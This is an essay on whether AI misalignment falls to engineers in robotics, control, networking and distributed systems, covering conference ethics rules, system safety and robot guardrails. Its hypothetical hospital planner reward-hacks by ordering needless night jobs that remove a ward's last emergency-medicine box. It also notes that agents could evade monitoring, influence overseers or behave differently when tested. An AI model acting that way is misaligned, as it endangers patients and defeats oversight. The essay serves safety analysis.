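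Machine-learning researchers often wrote about privacy, fairness, robustness and safety in their statements. Ashurst and colleagues list the 30 most frequent words that they linked to effects on society. "Autonomous" appears 240 times and "safety" 202 times, but "alignment" is not on the list. Unless they counted it as a technical term, it must have appeared no more than about 200 times in 1,898 statements. The researchers had to write about harm and could choose which harms to discuss. Word counts are an unreliable guide, but these suggest that misalignment was not a common choice.

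NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and they introduced a checklist whose questions include whether the paper discusses potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit.

The ethics review grew at the same time. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe its purpose as "educational, not prohibitive". They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers received conditional acceptances for ethical reasons, and all were eventually accepted. The main track rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not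 realistically have fixed the problems in time.

Flagging for ethics review was inconsistent. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not random. Still, whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

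### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist. In its code of ethics, the conference tells authors to consider whether their technology could injure or kill people through "its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". Harm from a misaligned robot would arguably count as a side effect. The conference is firmer about weapons and doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make them more lethal.

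ICML requires a separate impact statement in 2026, but authors whose work has only the well-known effects of advancing machine learning may copy a sentence saying that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper.

At both conferences, ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but can't reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. Ethics can also affect ordinary scores. On its review form, ICML reserves the two highest recommendations for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. It also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, which should reduce the temptation to hide it.

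None of ICML's categories for flagging a paper is about misalignment. Its *Research Ethics* lists discrimination, inappropriate applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. A misaligned planner might fit under inappropriate applications, but the example there is about weapons and human rights. ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, but risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside a paper's scope.

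Suppose the team behind the hospital robot submitted its training method to ICML. If the team knew that the reward for closed jobs had a loophole, ICML would expect them to discuss it, because the risk comes directly from their method. If they had never noticed the loophole, they could copy the stock sentence in good faith, and a reviewer would need to know about reward hacking to object.

These rules already apply to some engineers in adjacent fields. ICML's list of topics includes robotics, decision and control, and distributed methods, so a roboticist who submits a paper there has to include an impact statement. Robotics conferences may have different rules. They have held workshops on ethics, but those workshops place no requirements on other papers at the conference.

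| Conference | Statement about effects on society | Approval for research on people | Ethics review | Can a paper fail on ethical grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Checklist for every paper, no separate section | The institution's process, or an informal equivalent if none exists | Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers | Yes, in extreme cases |
| ICML, 2026 | Separate section, often just a stock sentence | Evidence of approval or exemption | Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers | Yes, in extreme cases |
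| SIGCOMM and IMC, as described in 2021 | None described | Required for research on users or their data | The programme committee may make its own assessment | Yes, but rarely |

The table is incomplete because the current rules of ICRA, IROS, RSS and CoRL in robotics, CDC and ACC in control, NSDI in networking, and OSDI and SOSP in computer systems have not been checked. These gaps don't show that robotics, control or distributed-systems conferences ask less of their authors than ICML does. The entries for SIGCOMM and IMC, two networking conferences, come from Prunkl and colleagues, and those conferences may have changed their rules since.

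### Why networking has ethics rules

Before researchers experiment on people, universities usually require them to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks for risks to the people in a study. Medical researchers have long worked with IRBs, but the boards used to be rare in computer science. Network researchers needed something similar because it can be hard to study the internet without affecting strangers.

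An early dispute was about infiltrating botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Researchers could learn a lot this way, but the infected computers belonged to people who had not agreed to take part. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the first papers on research ethics in this area to 2009. The debate led to the Menlo Report, published in 2012 with a companion in 2013. The report set out ethical principles for research on information and communication technology, and researchers still refer to it.

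The Encore paper became a test of whether the community agreed on what those principles meant in practice. The researchers wanted to find out which websites governments were censoring, so they collected data through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without those people's knowledge or consent. In a country with a repressive government, this could have made it look as if someone had tried to visit a banned website. After long debates, the SIGCOMM programme committee published the paper in 2015, but added a statement at the beginning describing the ethical controversy.

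This compromise let other researchers see the method and the committee's concerns. It also put the committee in the awkward position of publishing work it had publicly questioned. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that ethical oversight is less effective when a community hasn't yet agreed on its norms.

IRB approval alone may not prevent such disputes. Hantke and colleagues cite work, based partly on the Encore case, that found the boards lacked technical expertise. A board used to reviewing questionnaires might not realise what a few lines of code in a browser could reveal. Conferences therefore have good reason to make their own assessments, and SIGCOMM, IMC and two related conferences reserved the right to do so.

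In a later controversy, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable changes to the Linux kernel without asking its maintainers. The kernel is the core of an operating system that many online services rely on. The maintainers objected to being part of an experiment. The research affected them even though they were not patients or survey respondents.

In all of these cases, the possible harm came from the research itself. Prunkl and colleagues call the networking conferences' assessments "narrow" because they concern direct effects during a study. Impact statements also cover what might happen when other people use the results.

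A network engineer who records the hospital robots' traffic might capture the names of nurses and patients, so a conference with these rules would expect approval and some protection for the data. Another engineer might design a faster protocol for the robots' status reports and test it in a simulated hospital. This study wouldn't need approval because it would involve no users or user data, even if robots later used the protocol to send false reports more quickly.

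Security researchers look somewhat further ahead. When they find a weakness in a product, they are expected to tell its maker before they publish, so that attackers can't exploit it first. Hantke and colleagues' account of research ethics covers harm from published results as well as harm from the research itself. Network engineers who also work on security may therefore be used to thinking about what happens after publication. But they mostly ask what an attacker could do with a result, and a misaligned system can cause harm without an attacker.

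### Do the statements become boilerplate?

The main objection to these requirements is that authors will write whatever gets their paper accepted. ICML practically encourages this with its stock sentence, although that may be more honest than asking a theorist to invent a social consequence.

Evidence from language research supports the objection. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists of papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question that required an explanation, about 45% gave no explanation or one of ten words or fewer. About 6% of the checklists contained logical contradictions. Jinnath and Zhao believe authors knew their answers would become public, so publicity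 alone did not make everyone careful.

These figures are a rough measure of quality, since a ten-word answer can be more informative than a long one. An author who truthfully ticks "no" also gives readers more information than one who ticks "yes" and refers them to an unrelated paragraph. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but this might only produce longer boilerplate.

Ethics statements can also get shorter once they are no longer new. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research. The statements averaged 8.1 sentences in 2022 and six in 2023. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and shorter statements may be better written. In AI music research, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that authors often left out ethics statements or wrote them without engaging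 with the ethical implications of their work. It criticises the NeurIPS checklist for making ethics look like bureaucracy.

Strict enforcement makes authors include an ethics section, but may not make them think about ethics. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, made these sections mandatory for 2025. In the first round, over 20% of submissions were rejected, mainly because they lacked the section, according to Hantke and colleagues. Many authors hadn't expected the rule. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security community, and several warned that too much regulation could lead people to have language models write their ethics sections. Interviewees also complained that the rules were inconsistent and changed from year to year. They wanted the rules to raise awareness and keep unethical work from being published, but the community's lack of ethics education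 was a major obstacle.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from what researchers do after review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or the authors withdrew them. They compared the ICLR version of each paper with the later one.

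| What changed in relation to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent and adding safety evaluations. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the paper's next version. One researcher interviewed for the study called peer review "really about an editorial process", but only three of the 25 researchers invited agreed to an interview, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this attitude is.

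The 83% of papers whose research didn't change may make ethics review look less effective than it is, partly because not every flag is justified. At NeurIPS in 2021, some flagged papers had two ethics reviewers, and in about 35% of those papers both reviewers found no ethical issue. If ICLR's flags were equally unreliable, about 158 of the 446 flagged papers would have needed no change, and the 76 that did change would make up about 26% of the rest. However, some of the 76 may have changed for reasons unrelated to the flag.

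The study also leaves out the papers a conference can influence most, which are those it is willing to accept. A conference can make acceptance depend on a change, as NeurIPS did with eight papers in 2021, but it can't require changes to a paper it has rejected. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that the study also misses researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag. Even so, it seems fairly likely that most authors treat an ethics flag as a problem with the paper rather than with the research.

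Part of the explanation is that authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time a reviewer reads their paper. Nishi and colleagues propose an early ethics submission, while researchers can still change their plans. They also want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper, so that the flags aren't lost after a rejection. Both ideas would add work for authors and reviewers, and the study tested neither.

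When NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020, 90% of papers contained more than an opt-out, as did 75% of theory papers, whose authors were explicitly allowed to skip the statement. Only about 6% of the robotics papers examined in *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* mentioned a social impact. These figures come from different fields and were produced by different methods, but a requirement very probably makes authors mention effects they would otherwise leave out. Some authors in the survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues thought the most valuable part was having to think about the question. NeurIPS gave little official guidance and dropped the requirement after one year, so the 2020 statements don't show what authors might have written with more practice.

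Even short statements can show which harms a field recognises. If ICRA collected one from every author, researchers could count how many roboticists mentioned robots pursuing the wrong goal. That would be better evidence of awareness than the existing surveys, most of which did not report roboticists' views separately. The count would still only show that authors had mentioned the problem, and some might have copied the sentence from a colleague.

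It is much less certain whether a requirement would make engineers think about misalignment. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their work. Very few addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Roboticists might similarly write about collisions and batteries, because those are the dangers they know. The nanoscientists who considered larger effects had involved specialists from other disciplines. A robotics team could do the same by asking a machine-learning researcher how the robot's planner might earn a reward without doing the job.

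## Is misalignment the business of engineers who do not train the models?

Misalignment is partly the business of engineers who do not train the models. They decide what a planner's commands can do, and some of them are better placed than the model's developer to block a bad command. But nobody can reasonably expect a control engineer to find out why a planner has learned the wrong goal. People who argue about this often have different failures in mind, so it helps to test each argument against the same failure.

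Suppose a hospital's planner sends a robot at two in the morning to take the box of emergency medicines from the top-floor ward down to the pharmacy. The planner is rewarded for finishing jobs on time, and it has learned to create collections nobody asked for at night, when the lift is free. The robot drives slowly, lifts the box carefully and gives way to a nurse. But the ward has no other box, so a patient who has a severe allergic reaction before morning may not get adrenaline in time. Who should have stopped the robot?

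### Leaving it to the developer

The people who trained the planner are the obvious ones to fix its misalignment, because they know what they rewarded and can examine and retrain it. Their repair would also reach every hospital that uses the planner, while a check that one hospital's engineers add protects only that hospital.

Engineers in the adjacent fields also have urgent dangers of their own. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that published robot foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests. A roboticist whose robot fails that often has a good reason to leave misalignment for later. The Institute, however, expects companies to fix such failures anyway, because nobody would buy the robots otherwise, and it worries more about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. That is good advice for a researcher choosing a topic, but less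 useful to a roboticist whose job is to fix the failures found in tests.

Extra checks can also do harm by blocking ordinary jobs. Suppose the fleet handles 1,000 jobs a day and four teams each add their own check for suspicious orders. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary jobs, independently of the others, together they block 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 78 jobs a day. Some of those would be urgent medicines, so four checks based on partial information could easily do more harm than the planner does.

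There is a strong case for giving the job to one team, but that team needn't be the developer's. The developer knows the planner better than anyone but doesn't know that the ward has only one box. The night nurse knows this, and it is in the hospital's stock records. Developers should have chosen a better reward and are the right people to repair the planner, but they are badly placed to stop this particular robot.

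### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason not to turn every engineer into an alignment specialist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and that society can manage most of its risks with familiar methods. They accept that everyday misalignment happens but call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

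They think the main defence against misalignment is downstream of the model, in things like cybersecurity and safety regulation. They first make this argument about misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so mail filters and trained staff have to catch the fraud. Giving the model far more information about its users might help it distinguish the two, but would violate least privilege, a basic security rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs.

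This view gives engineers outside machine learning a lot of work, most of which they already understand. If a human porter needs a nurse's signature to remove emergency medicines, the robot should need one too. The engineers who build that rule into the fleet service don't have to know what reward hacking is, and the same rule would stop a thief or a confused pharmacist. The rule has to stay in place after automation, though, and a hospital that buys robots to save nurses' time may well drop the signature.

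Narayanan and Kapoor also expect testing to catch bad systems early. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The hospital's planner might pass such tests, because the hospital scores it on jobs finished on time and it finishes many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing agents that score well without doing what was intended. A boat in a racing game, for example, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The planner is only ineffective on most nights, but it becomes dangerous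 when somebody needs the box.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Speed matters because a hospital has time to discover such faults if it takes ten years to hand its medicines over to robots, but may not if it takes one.

Existing practice also needs upkeep. In a later piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They concede that governments have invested too little in it, and they name hospitals among the places poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Familiar methods could probably handle much of the everyday risk, but only where someone maintains them, and in a hospital full of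 robots that person would often be a network or distributed-systems engineer.

### A ward without emergency medicines

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued since the 1990s that accidents seldom come from one broken part. *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post on this work, quotes the central claim: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a gun. It is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Leveson adds that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability.

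*Safety-III* is about health care, so its method is easy to apply to the hospital robot. Engineers first find out which losses the people involved consider unacceptable. They then look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses, and work out how the system could get into each one. Here the loss is a patient's death, and the hazard is a ward without emergency medicines, whether a planner, a porter or a thief took the box.

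Leveson would rather eliminate a hazard than make it rarer, and would rather make it rarer than limit the damage afterwards. For instance, hospital staff sometimes connect a patient's tubes wrongly, and a manufacturer can prevent this by giving each kind of tube a connector that doesn't fit the others. On the ward, the equivalent would be keeping the box in a cupboard that robots can't open. Requiring a nurse's signature would be second best, followed by an alarm when the box leaves the ward. For this one hazard, a locked cupboard is better than any amount of work on the planner, and a carpenter could fit it without knowing how the planner works. But robots have to carry some medicines, so the hospital can't lock everything away.

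*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's essay, argues that AI is only a component, so it can't itself be safe or unsafe. It compares AI to a hard disk, which is neither until somebody builds it into a system, such as a hospital record system with no other copy of the data. The comparison is reasonable for a model that reads X-rays, but it fits a planner less well because a planner, unlike a disk, can find ways around the safeguards in the system it is part of.

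*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on AI that takes its title from a book by Leveson, explains that this difference matters because capable AI agents can act on the controls meant to restrain them, for example by escaping monitoring or influencing the people in charge. If the hospital requires a signature, a planner that still pursues easy jobs may learn which nurses sign without reading. The developer therefore still has a duty to correct the model's goal, even if the system around the model is made safer.

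Another danger is that nobody will take on a responsibility that everyone shares. Leveson's book, as the essay quotes it, calls for responsibility to be "distributed in an appropriate way", and Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this to AI, with controls in the technical, social and institutional parts of a system. The essay suggests a practical way to distribute responsibility, based on the idea that anyone who controls a process needs to observe it, understand what they observe, decide what to do and be able to act. Applying this to the emergency box gives a fairly clear result, although the details would differ in a real hospital.

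| Who | What they can know about the order | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Why the planner gives such orders, but not that the box is the ward's last | Retrain the planner, which takes time |
| Roboticists | What the cameras show, including the label on the box | Make the robot refuse anything with an emergency label |
| Control engineers | The robot's path, speed and grip | Stop the robot, if something else detects the problem |
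| Network engineers | That the order came from the real planner | Cut the planner off, which also stops good orders |
| Distributed-systems engineers | The order, who requested it and, with access, the ward's stock | Hold the job until a nurse approves it |
| Ward staff | That the box is the last one | Refuse, if the system asks them |

The fleet-service engineers are the best placed of the four groups because they can compare the order with the stock record and ask someone who knows the ward. This needs one check instead of four, and it works even if they have not guessed what is wrong with the planner. Control engineers can do little by themselves, but they have to make sure that a stop command gets through.

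### Guarding the body and not the decisions

The robot with the box is a good example of the complaint that robot safety work guards the wrong layer, preventing collisions but leaving the model's decisions unguarded. The robot's speed and distance from people would pass a safety filter. Alt and colleagues give the similar example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which existing standards don't cover.

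Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, make the distinction more precise by separating three kinds of safety. Action safety concerns physical limits such as collisions and force. Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense in context, so that a robot doesn't put a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and can trust it over time. The order to take the box meets the standard for action safety but not for decision safety. It may meet the human-centred standard for weeks, because the nurses expect the robot to carry boxes politely at night.

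The paper also examines where engineers could put safeguards and finds a gap in each place. Training the model to behave well leaves nothing to stop the robot when the training fails. Filters on movement can't detect a harmful intention. Checks on decisions sometimes can, but they often depend on a complete set of written rules, and those that use language models may hallucinate or be manipulated. The paper therefore proposes combining several safeguards. A monitor watches the robot's perception, planning and control. One gate screens each plan and sends bad ones back to the planner, and another enforces physical limits on movement. Both gates are outside the model, so a failure in the model doesn't disable them.

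The criticism that safety work targets the wrong layer is fair for the standards and for most robotics research from before foundation models. It goes too far if it means that nobody checks robots' decisions, since Kim, Chen and colleagues cite 16 works on ways to do so. It is also unfair to engineers who work on physical safety, because a robot that brings the right medicine but hits the patient's shin still needs a better filter on its movements.

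In *Science Robotics* in April 2026, Robey and colleagues argued that aligning the model is not enough to make a robot safe. Several of them work at the University of Pennsylvania, and its robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, summarised the argument in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). A chatbot can treat some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous in any context. A robot has to take account of its surroundings, because it can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto somebody's hand. Jailbreaking is another reason not to rely on the model alone. The article recommends clearer rules for the model, safety checkpoints at several stages of the robot's system, and training data that includes safety information.

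The developer, or whoever writes the model's standing instructions, is mostly responsible for the rules and the training data, while roboticists and fleet engineers are responsible for the checkpoints. All of these defences need the right context. The box is a harder case than the hot water because no camera can show that the ward lacks a second one. A gate with access to the stock record could stop the robot, but one that relied on the camera alone would probably let it proceed unless somebody had labelled the box.

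Roboticists may find this way of thinking easier than machine-learning specialists do. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that researchers on foundation models mostly treat safety as a property of the model, while designers of autonomous robots rarely assume that a learned policy will behave correctly in all circumstances. It also warns that no unifying theory describes how guarantees combine across layers. Adding a second gate presumably improves safety, but nobody can yet say by how much.

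Stopping a whole fleet of robots is harder than stopping one. Alt and colleagues point out that it might require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while a permanent remote connection to every robot creates security and privacy risks. The roboticists and network engineers who design the fleet have to choose between these options long before anyone finds out what the planner has learned.

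### Koopman's four subjects

*Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports a talk by Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the mid-1990s. Koopman said that anyone working on embodied AI should understand safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction, and that people who have never read anything on one of these subjects should not be doing this work.

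This requires literacy rather than expertise, so it is compatible with a division of labour. The fleet engineer can leave the planner's training to others and still ask what the training rewards. In the hospital, that question might have been enough. But engineers who read about machine learning may still not ask it.

Engineers whose work seems unrelated to safety may most need to understand misalignment. In an interview for Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Koopman imagines a rental scooter whose payment system wrongly registers the ride as unpaid and jams on the brake without checking whether the scooter is moving. Its developers may never have thought of the payment software as part of the brakes. Koopman also stresses that code can be free of defects and still meet dangerous requirements. A fleet service that relays every order from the planner promptly and without error could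 be an example.

Koopman says a very large fraction of people in the field lack at least one piece of the necessary background, particularly the law on negligence. This is the impression of an experienced consultant with a book on the subject, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### What AI safety researchers miss

Koopman also complains that many AI specialists don't understand what safety assurance involves, and that there is a widespread belief that testing is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) agree in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient.

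To be 95% confident that the planner gives a harmful order less than once in a million jobs, the hospital would need to see about three million jobs in a row without one. At 1,000 jobs a day, that takes more than eight years, and a new version of the planner would restart the count. The calculation assumes that the planner behaves the same way in tests as on the wards, which a misaligned one might not. Engineers therefore need reasons beyond test results to trust the design.

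In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) want AI safety research to reconnect with traditional safety engineering. They argue that presenting the subject mainly as a matter of human extinction may exclude people who care about safety but approach it from other angles, and may create resistance among those who doubt predictions of extinction. This could well apply to control engineers with long experience of preventing crashes.

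Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence is a review of 383 papers, most of them peer reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", such as agents that bypass their reward signals. Research on agents whose goals don't match human preferences was grouped separately, under a lack of control enforcement. They see close parallels between this literature and older fields. Work on keeping a learning agent within constraints resembles control theory, for example, and work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering.

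The review is good evidence that AI safety covers much more than extinction, but its proportions are less reliable. The search combined AI terms with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align". Researchers often use "robust" for methods that cope with noisy data, so the search was bound to find many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all discussions on AI safety forums. Parallels between two literatures also don't show that either group reads the other's work.

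Some people clearly think misalignment is the business of engineers who do not train the models. The *Engineering a Safer World* essay is by someone who worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, helping to model how people might lose control of AI. The team started from one of Leveson's diagrams. In April 2026, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute offered a webcast on a hazard analysis method, based on system theory, for systems that include AI (SEI, 2026).

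A safety engineer working with the planner's developers would probably have listed "ward without emergency medicines" as a hazard before training began, but might have expected the cause to be a forgetful porter or a faulty stock count. Only someone familiar with reward hacking would have suggested that the planner might send for the medicine box just to improve its score.

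## How could safety norms spread into these fields?

A safety norm is a field's shared expectation about which risks its members must consider and how. It can spread through people who work in two fields, research funding, gatekeepers' rules, and pressure from accidents and the law. Nobody seems to have studied how concern about misalignment spreads among robotics, control, networking and distributed-systems engineers, so the evidence comes from related cases. The two best-documented cases, from internet standards and chemical engineering, suggest that a rule can reach a whole field but changes little until somebody writes detailed guidance and teaches people to use it.

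### People who work in two fields

A hazard analyst who knows about reward hacking can suggest causes that colleagues would miss, but such people are probably scarce. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured a similar scarcity within AI research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They compared AI safety, which they associate with alignment, robustness and long-term risk, to AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and AI's immediate effects on society.

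Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them in machine learning and language processing. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept papers that matched at least one, and had a language model filter out irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matches that were safety keywords, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scored 0.75. A score of 1 counted as pure safety and a score of 0 as pure ethics, and only 9.5% of the papers fell in between. They then scored authors the same way and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

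In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The separate figures for the two communities imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between them. These three types of link account for all the collaborations, yet 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had mixed scores. The calculation therefore seems either to omit these authors or to assign each of them to one community. Omitting them would make the divide look wider than it is, because they are the people most likely to bridge it.

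The links between the safety and ethics communities also depend heavily on a few authors. The best-connected 1% lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them, but most of this concentration would exist without any divide, because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the community labels on the same network, the figure was still 52.9%. The distance between authors is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

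None of the twelve conferences is in robotics, control, networking or distributed systems, so the study offers these fields only an analogy and a method. The method would be fairly easy to reuse. Someone could add the proceedings of ICRA, CDC, SIGCOMM and SOSP to the machine-learning papers and count the authors who link each field to alignment research. They would need to choose keywords carefully, since "safety" at a control conference usually means keeping a system within a set of states. The same few people keep appearing on programmes about AI safety in control, so the most useful test there might be to remove George Pappas, Jaime Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy from the network and count the remaining links.

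Even a good count of collaborations between fields would measure contact rather than the spread of safety norms. A roboticist may write one paper on alignment with a friend from another department, then return to research on grippers without changing how anyone in the laboratory tests a robot.

### What happened to ARIA's money

Funders can create such contacts deliberately. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024. It draws on control theory and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification.

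In the original plan, people would model the system's surroundings mathematically and specify acceptable behaviour. An AI would then propose a controller, along with a certificate showing that the controller met the specification. The certificate might be a control barrier function, which is often hard to find but much easier to check. A small, trusted program would check the certificate, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

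One kind of specification that the programme aims to express limits how likely a harmful outcome may be, compared with doing nothing. This would suit the hospital robot well. For example, engineers could require that the robot make a ward no more likely to run out of emergency medicines than if the robot had stayed in its charging bay. This requirement would cover a planner with the wrong goal, provided the model of the hospital included the ward's stock.

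ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Two of them concern distributed systems. Nobuko Yoshida's team at Oxford works on protocols for distributed autonomous processes, and Alexandra Silva's team at University College London and Cornell works on automated reasoning about randomised distributed systems. Vanessa Kosoy's project comes from alignment theory. Nine titles refer to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, or to its concepts. No title mentions robots or control, although some of the work on certificates is close to control theory. ARIA also funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy. Judging by these lists, ARIA funded many more theorists than practising engineers, although one applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

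ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part of the programme, and it funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In late 2025 it cancelled that part and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing first-round projects could finish.

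Nora Ammann, who succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director, explained the reasons in a revised plan in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so building specialised AI systems seemed less useful than building tools that any AI could use. ARIA had also hoped to build a consensus around the safety norm that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals. About two years after the programme began, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

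Ammann still lists robots in human environments, industrial control, telecommunications networks and agreement among replicated computers as possible applications. But cybersecurity comes first, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. A funding call for security-critical systems closed on 1 July. It was worth between £2 million and £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). The shift to cybersecurity may well be right for Britain's security, but it moves money further from robot foundation models, whose safety the Physical AI Safety Institute already considers almost unfunded.

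ARIA's experience suggests that funding can bring new people to a problem within months, but that a funder can also change its mind before a field has developed its own practices. It is unknown whether the funded researchers now think differently about misalignment. Some of them may have already been doing similar mathematics and found a new justification for funding it.

### How internet standards got their security sections

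Engineers who write internet standards, which are published as Requests for Comments (RFCs), have had to include a section on harm for more than thirty years. *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) required every RFC to contain a section on the security considerations of its main topic, but the instruction was one sentence long and gave no advice on what to write. The document's own security section stated that it raised no security issues and referred readers to section 6, which is about introductions, instead of section 8, which contains the security rule.

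Many authors did no better. In March 1997, 24 specialists met at Bell Labs to discuss the internet's security, and one of their aims was to get rid of the phrase "security issues are not discussed in this memo". Bellovin (1998), in *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop*, concluded that this would require guidance on what an acceptable analysis looks like. Protocol designers often had "neither the time nor the interest nor the training" to do security work, and nobody could order the security specialists, who were volunteers, to do it for them. (Authors at NeurIPS faced a similar lack of guidance when the conference required impact statements in 2020.)

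The guidance on writing security considerations sections in RFCs took six years to complete. Atkinson's early draft, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (1997), had a bracketed note in place of the outline of a good section. Bellovin's report gave a short list of requirements, and Rescorla and Korver (2003) wrote the full version, under the same title as Atkinson's draft. They described earlier sections as "relatively weak".

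Their guidance replaces the general question "is it secure?" with specific ones. Authors must consider at least six forms of attack, including eavesdropping and the replay of old messages, and identify ways an attacker could make the service unavailable. They must state which attacks the protocol prevents, which it doesn't, and which are out of scope and why. They should also describe the risk that remains once the defences are in place. If they tell users to run the protocol over something secure, they must specify what protection they expect from it.

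Rescorla and Korver also included worked examples. The original email standard had no security section, so they took the section from its successor and extended it to cover problems such as spam and forged senders. The steering group that approves standards could enforce some of this, and would generally refuse a protocol without strong authentication, meaning a reliable way to establish who is communicating.

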